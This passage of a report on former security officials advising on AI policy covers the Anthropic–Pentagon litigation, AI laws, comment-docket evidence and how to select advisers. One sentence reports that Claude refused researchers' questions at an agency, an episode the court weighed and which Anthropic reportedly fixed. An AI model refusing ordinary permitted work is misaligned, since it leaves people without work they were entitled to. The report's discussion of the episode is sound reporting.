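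The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused in April to suspend the designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026) and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority decided that this doesn't require bad intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges needed only to find Hegseth's decision reasonable, and the majority read unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused researchers'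 questions at one agency. Lin had looked at the same episode and found that Anthropic fixed the problem promptly.

The two courts also disagreed about procedure. Hegseth had skipped steps that the 2018 law requires before a designation, but the appeals court called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Anthropic has therefore won back only part of what it lost. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the related orders at other agencies. The 2018 designation stands, so the Pentagon can tell its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the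 full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### What the former officials could protect

The council's members were very well qualified to advise on such a dispute. ExecutiveBiz lists among them Christopher Fonzone, who had run the Justice Department office that tells presidents what the law allows. Another member, Dave Luber, had been director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. Anthropic also had contacts in Trump's circle. It had recently put a former Trump deputy chief of staff on its board and had explored taking money from a fund led by Donald Trump Jr., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

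The council's actions during the dispute are not public, so it may have argued for or against a compromise. It did not prevent the designation, and probably no one could have while Anthropic kept its two conditions. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two companies' different outcomes probably had more to do with the terms each would accept than with the quality of their advisers.

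Other former officials publicly took Anthropic's side. More than two dozen people, including former defence and intelligence officials, signed a letter dated 5 March to the leaders of both armed services committees in Congress, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*. Nearly two dozen former senior officers filed a brief in the California case, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* reports, and former senior national-security officials filed one in Washington in April. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington, so the briefs can't have decided both cases. The Washington judges deferred to the serving secretary of defence and gave less weight to the former officials' standing.

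Procedural knowledge was more useful. Someone who had worked with these laws could have told Anthropic in February which steps Hegseth was about to skip, though a good law firm could have given the same advice. The skipped steps helped Anthropic win in California.

Anthropic's technology probably protected it more than its advisers did. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills, and the National Security Agency began using it within weeks, according to news reports cited by Lin. Government officials privately told Axios that Anthropic was a large part of why America led China in using AI for defence.

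One lost dispute is not a fair measure of the council's work, because members may have settled smaller disagreements that never reached the press. But they can't take credit for Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon agreement, which the company won in July 2025, a month before it announced the council.

The case may also have left other AI companies worse off. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government can now use a law meant for hostile suppliers against any American company whose terms obstruct it. A developer that wants to forbid certain military uses of its model has to consider that risk, whoever its advisers are.

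### Laws written outside the security system

Most of the binding rules on frontier AI come from legislatures in which national-security officials had no leading part.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission lawyer, led the drafting. The Commission had earlier taken advice from 52 experts, mostly from universities, companies and civil society. Two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, steered the bill through. Tudorache is a partial exception to the absence of national-security insiders, since he had been Romania's interior minister, a post that covers the police. The Act became law in 2024.

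National-security interests did change the EU AI Act. The Commission's proposal exempted AI built or used only for military purposes. The member governments widened this in the Council to cover defence and national security too, and the final Act keeps their wording. The two versions of the clause and the record of who changed it are better evidence of influence than anything in the American cases. But the governments used their influence to exempt their own security services from the Act. EU treaties leave national security to member states, so the governments had a strong legal argument and needed no special access.

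Outside experts wrote the code of practice on how developers can comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Bengio chaired one of the working groups on the most serious risks. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the British technology secretary and helped found Britain's institute. His inside experience of building a testing body carried over to another government because the code deals with the same kind of tests.

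California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, a former city attorney, wrote the bill with support from advocacy groups such as the youth-led Encode. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener the year before and asked three academics and policy experts for advice. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. His White House work was on domestic policy, and he was later a justice of California's supreme court. The group recommended more transparency, and the new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

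The main sponsors of New York's bill were Alex Bores, a computer scientist who had worked at the data company Palantir, and Andrew Gounardes, a lawyer. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has followed with its own frontier AI law.

California's law mainly addresses security dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyber attacks. Legislators without a security career could evidently write rules on these subjects, with help from AI researchers and from threshold language the federal government had already worked out. The laws show that security insiders are not required, though insiders may still be useful in Congress, where an AI bill is much harder to pass than in a state legislature.

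Laws are also harder to undo than most of what insiders helped to make in Washington. Trump revoked Biden's order on his own, but he needs a court or Congress to get rid of California's law. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to start challenging state AI laws. People who know the executive branch can help a president act within months where he already has the legal power, as with chip exports. But a career at the Pentagon or in intelligence is poor preparation for winning the votes needed when he lacks that power.

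### Who brings evidence to the agencies

Federal agencies have also asked the public for views on AI dozens of times. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked at who supported their answers with evidence. They found 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) at 10 agencies, and kept only those that had led to some government response. They started with 13,698 comments and had 2,664 after removing mass-campaign letters, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages.

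A language model then identified the sources each comment cited. When the researchers checked its results against a set they had labelled by hand, about four in five of the citations it found were correct. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that businesses cited, in comments of equal length.

| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
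|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 (unclear) | 1.2 (unclear) |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 (unclear) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (unclear) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Unclear" means that the difference from businesses could be due to chance. The paper's detailed results show that only civil society groups and trade associations supplied significantly more legal sources than businesses. The abstract leaves out trade associations and includes universities and government bodies, which the detailed results don't support.

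Businesses cited websites far more than anything else. This surprised the researchers, because critics of the AI industry fear that it overwhelms regulators with technical evidence. But trade associations often speak for the same companies, and they cited the law more than any other group. A company can leave the legal argument to its association and write about its own products. A few organisations of various kinds also promote their own work heavily. Thirty-eight commenters, 5 per cent of the total, made more than half of all self-citations.

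The study cannot show whether any of this evidence changed a decision. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, and Tran and colleagues did not examine what agencies did with the citations. They also did not record which commenters employed former officials. A company that submits a weak comment may have better ways to be heard, while a university professor who cites 40 papers can usually only submit to the docket. Nvidia's lawyer, for example, joined a call with US agencies to discuss the company's Chinese customers.

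An agency may cite a comment without acting on it. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarise his results, agencies made no change to the binding text roughly two thirds of the time when they cited a comment. They often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A nonprofit that counts how often a final rule mentions its name could therefore easily overestimate its success, because the count only measures attention.

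*When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that public commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of policy. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A former rule-writer could give a nonprofit the same advice in an afternoon, and could tell it which of its demands to present as clarifications.

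## How to judge an adviser's record

The length of a former official's career is the easiest part of her record to check, but in the jobs researchers have studied, it only very weakly predicts how well someone will do in the next job. An organisation therefore has to find out what she did in those years and whether the post it wants to fill calls for the same work.

### What years of experience predict

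*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 samples of workers to test whether the experience employers commonly ask for predicts how people do after they are hired. Across 44 samples with 11,785 workers, prior experience had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.11 with performance in training and zero with whether people left. Experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations was barely a better predictor of job performance, with a correlation of 0.07.

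Suppose an employer picks two workers at random and bets that the one with more experience is better at the job. If experience and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.06 between them means the employer wins about 52 per cent of the time.

One likely reason is that most of the studies recorded how long people had worked rather than how well. Van Iddekinge and colleagues add, in an article for LSE, that the same job title can mean different work in two organisations. But they also found that experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, and that experience of particular tasks predicted how well they did in training. According to ScienceForWork's *Recruitment*, a summary of the research, experience was also somewhat more useful in highly complex jobs, which probably include advising on AI policy. In Florida State University's *Work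 experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van Iddekinge advised measuring experience better rather than ignoring it.

Few of those workers can have resembled a retired ambassador. Many studies used supervisors' ratings, which may not reflect how an adviser's contacts and standing help an organisation. The samples also include only people whom employers had hired, so we can't tell from them how someone with no relevant experience would have done. The research is a good reason not to prefer 25 years in government to ten, but a much weaker reason to treat someone who has never written a rule as equal to someone who has. If experience helps most in the first months of a job, it should be worth more on a short contract, such as help during a 60-day comment period, than in a permanent post.

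### Better ways to choose

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares experience with other ways of choosing staff. The follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the new estimates beside those Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. The table gives correlations with job performance, and its last column shows how much results differ between workplaces.

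| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Level exceeded in about nine workplaces out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The estimates fell because researchers reduced a statistical correction. An employer that hires only people with high test scores never sees how low scorers would have performed, so the correlation between scores and performance among its staff is too low, and researchers adjust it upwards. But about 80 per cent of the studies tested current employees, whom employers had mostly chosen in other ways, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' would. Sackett and colleagues argue that a large correction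 made no sense for these studies. Other specialists disagree, but years of experience comes last in the table under either set of estimates.

An informal conversation with a prospective adviser, such as lunch with a retired general, is an unstructured interview. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on the same scale. At a correlation of 0.42, the employer in the earlier bet would win about 64 per cent of the time.

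The methods that did best were mostly specific to the job. An organisation that wants help with chip rules could give each candidate a real proposed rule and two hours to mark the clauses that are still open to change, name the offices that will object and redraft one paragraph. Nobody has tested this on AI policy advisers, and some senior people would refuse to sit a test. A short paid project would give much the same information.

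### How well experts forecast

Organisations also ask former officials for predictions, such as whether the Senate will pass a bill or how Beijing will react to a new chip rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing how well experts make such predictions. Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). They typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election.

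The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome equal odds, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Neither qualifications nor access to classified information separated the better forecasters from the worse. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports that years of experience and forecasting within one's own field made no difference either. Style of thinking did matter, as people who drew on many ideas and often said "however" forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

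The test was hard on the experts. Collins points out that every answer offered was plausible, which helps a random guesser. He also notes that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that experts are very good at asking questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he said it was dangerous to ignore them completely.

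*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) provides the closest evidence on national-security insiders. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners studying at four defence colleges. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. When officials put the chance at 90 per cent, the statement was true 58 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

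Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25, and the average official scored 0.28. Officials usually gave higher odds to true statements than to false ones, so they did know something, but their overconfidence outweighed that knowledge. A randomly chosen group, who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' errors, averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. That is a real improvement, but still worse than always answering "50 per cent".

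These were quick survey answers, and an official with a month and a team may do much better. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the unit's analysts were underconfident. Ordinary people who took one of Friedman's surveys online were about as overconfident as the officials, so the problem isn't limited to people with security careers.

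Technical knowledge seems to help a little with predictions about AI itself. A 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants, some of them specialists in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both underestimated AI, but the specialists did so less. They gave an average probability of 25 per cent to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while the superforecasters gave 10 per cent. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

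An organisation that wants predictions should ask several advisers separately for probabilities, use the median and record the results. One former official's confident prediction of what China will do is much less useful than her list of things it might do.

### Which tasks suit which people

Most organisations that advertise for a "policy adviser" have a more specific task in mind. The table matches five common tasks to the assets each task requires.

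| Task | What it needs most | Insider who fits | Who may serve better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a bill | Procedural knowledge of that legislature | Former committee staffer | A state legislator's former aide, for a state bill |
| Answering a proposed rule | Subject knowledge and legal argument | Former rule-writer from the same agency | A technical expert working with a lawyer |
| Briefing intelligence officials | Standing, and a sense of how they weigh evidence | Former analyst, ideally with an active clearance | A technical expert, if the question is what a model can do |
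| Preparing talks between governments | Knowledge of the other side, and contacts abroad | Diplomat who has dealt with that government | An engineer, on how to verify a promise |
| Reviewing a company's safety policy | Knowledge of how to test AI models | Former evaluator at a government institute | An independent auditor or security engineer |

Drafting a bill also requires a lawyer, since a loose definition can exempt the companies the bill is aimed at. For a bill in Sacramento or Albany, a state legislator's former aide knows the committee calendar and what changes the governor's office will want, which a Pentagon veteran does not. 80,000 Hours notes that states move much faster than Washington and that fewer people compete for state jobs, though a federal law could override state laws.

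A proposed rule often depends on technical detail. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole on remote access to chips, which 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* cites as evidence that agreeing on the aim is the easy part. Spotting a gap like the one that let the A800 chip through requires an engineer, though not necessarily a leading researcher. According to the 80,000 Hours newsletter *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, experts in Washington say a computer science degree or a master's in machine learning can be highly sought after in policy jobs. If these modest credentials are enough, a small nonprofit could hire a junior engineer and a part-time former official for less than it would pay one famous adviser.

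A former analyst knows what intelligence officials expect from a briefing, but may share people's tendency to believe whichever claim they are asked about. Friedman measured this tendency by asking some participants how likely a claim was, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asking others about its opposite. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they came to 110. An adviser who asks officials only whether a model could help terrorists build a weapon may therefore get too much agreement. She would do better to present rival explanations of the evidence together. She should also give numerical probabilities, because statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

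Experience with the country involved matters more than rank for talks between governments. A diplomat who spent her career on trade with the European Union has little special insight into the Chinese government. A treaty lawyer can tell negotiators which promises would need the Senate's consent.

Former officials have the least to offer on a company's safety policy, because the reviewer has to judge whether a test would detect the danger it is meant to detect and whether the company could meet its own conditions for delaying a release. A counterintelligence officer could still improve the section on theft, and a former regulator could improve the section on reporting incidents.

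### Checking a claim of influence

A candidate might say, "I led the government's policy on remote access to chips from the first memo to enforcement." That claim covers at least four policy stages, and few people play a leading part in so many. Applying six checks to each stage separately would show how much of the claim is true.

1. Establish the exact role. Ask for her title, her dates, whom she reported to, and whether she drafted the text, commented on it, approved it or briefed someone who did. If she arrived in March, she did not write the January memo.

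2. Compare the text before and after. Anyone can find the proposed and final versions of a rule, or a bill as its sponsor introduced it and as the committee sent it on. She should be able to point to a clause, explain what it replaced and say who resisted the change. Government keeps many internal drafts secret, so a candidate who can't show one may still be telling the truth. For work on enforcement, ask for a published guidance note or the name of a case.

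3. Ask other people. The most useful are an official from a department that opposed her and a junior colleague who worked on the drafts. Ask them who mattered before mentioning her version. Honest people misremember too. According to Collins, many of Tetlock's experts later believed that they had given higher odds to what happened than they really had.

4. Date the experience. Ask which of the officials she dealt with are still in their posts, since contacts fade much faster than knowledge of procedure. Then ask what has changed in the procedure since she left. A candidate who doesn't know has stopped following it.

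5. Look for party ties. Campaign work is usually on a CV, and the Federal Election Commission publishes larger donations. What matters is which party controls the office that the adviser would have to persuade.

6. Get a written list of her current clients, funders, board seats and shareholdings. Compare it with lobbying disclosures and company websites, and ask for a new list every year. A lawyer should check whether any federal limits on contacting her old department still apply.

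The invented candidate might end up claiming only that she joined after the first memo, commented on two drafts for the National Security Council, and chaired the meeting at which the departments agreed a threshold. She had no part in enforcement. Her experience is still valuable, and an organisation can use the narrower claim to decide what to ask her to do.

### Three candidates for two posts

Suppose a nonprofit is hiring two advisers, one to respond to proposed rules on chip exports and one to review AI companies' safety policies. The three candidates are hypothetical.

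The former White House official was a senior director on the National Security Council staff for three years, until January 2025. She chaired meetings on chip controls but never drafted a rule. She is well known in Washington, but she was a Democratic appointee and most of her contacts left when she did.

The career export-control officer spent 18 years at the Bureau of Industry and Security and retired this spring. He wrote rules and licensing guidance, and many of his former colleagues still work at the bureau. Few people outside the field have heard of him.

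The AI evaluator tested models for six years at a company and a nonprofit, then spent one year at the government's testing centre. She has never worked on a regulation.

The table scores each candidate from 0 to 5. In practice, the knowledge scores would come from a structured interview and a work sample, and the other scores from the six checks. The scores and weights are illustrative, and no study has established what the weights should be.

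| | White House official | Export-control officer | AI evaluator | Weight for chip rules | Weight for safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking procedure | 3 | 5 | 1 | 35% | 10% |
| Chips and export controls | 3 | 5 | 1 | 35% | 5% |
| AI testing | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10% | 60% |
| Contacts still in office | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Standing | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10% | 20% |
| **Total for chip rules** | 2.90 | 4.20 | 1.70 | | |
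| **Total for safety policies** | 2.15 | 1.95 | 3.85 | | |

Each total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. The officer's total for the chip-rule post is 0.35 × 5 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.10 × 2 = 4.20. He ranks first for that post and last for the other, while the evaluator does the reverse, because the two posts give different weights to the same scores.

The White House official has the most impressive CV but comes second both times. To put her first for the chip-rule post, the nonprofit would have to raise the weight on standing from 10 per cent to more than 37 per cent and cut the other weights in proportion. That might be reasonable if it wanted someone to chair a public commission or get meetings with ministers abroad, but that is a different job and should be advertised as one. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and her contacts score rose from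 2 to 5, her total would increase by only 0.3.

Some of the gaps mean little. For the safety-policy post, the White House official leads the officer by 0.2, and lowering her score for standing by one point would produce a tie. The nonprofit should choose the weights before it reads any applications, so that whoever is hiring can't adjust them to suit a favourite. Two people should also score the candidates separately and discuss any scores that differ by more than a point.

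Adding up scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness that should rule a candidate out. Someone who scores 1 on AI testing can't review a safety policy, however well known she is. Requiring at least a 3 on AI testing would rule out everyone but the evaluator.

Conflicts of interest should be judged separately from the total. Suppose the sixth check shows that the officer advises a server exporter two days a week. His total would still be 4.20, but he would be helping to respond to rules that decide what his client can sell. The nonprofit could ask him to give up the client. If he refused, it could hire the White House official and pay a retired licensing officer with no such client to read her drafts.
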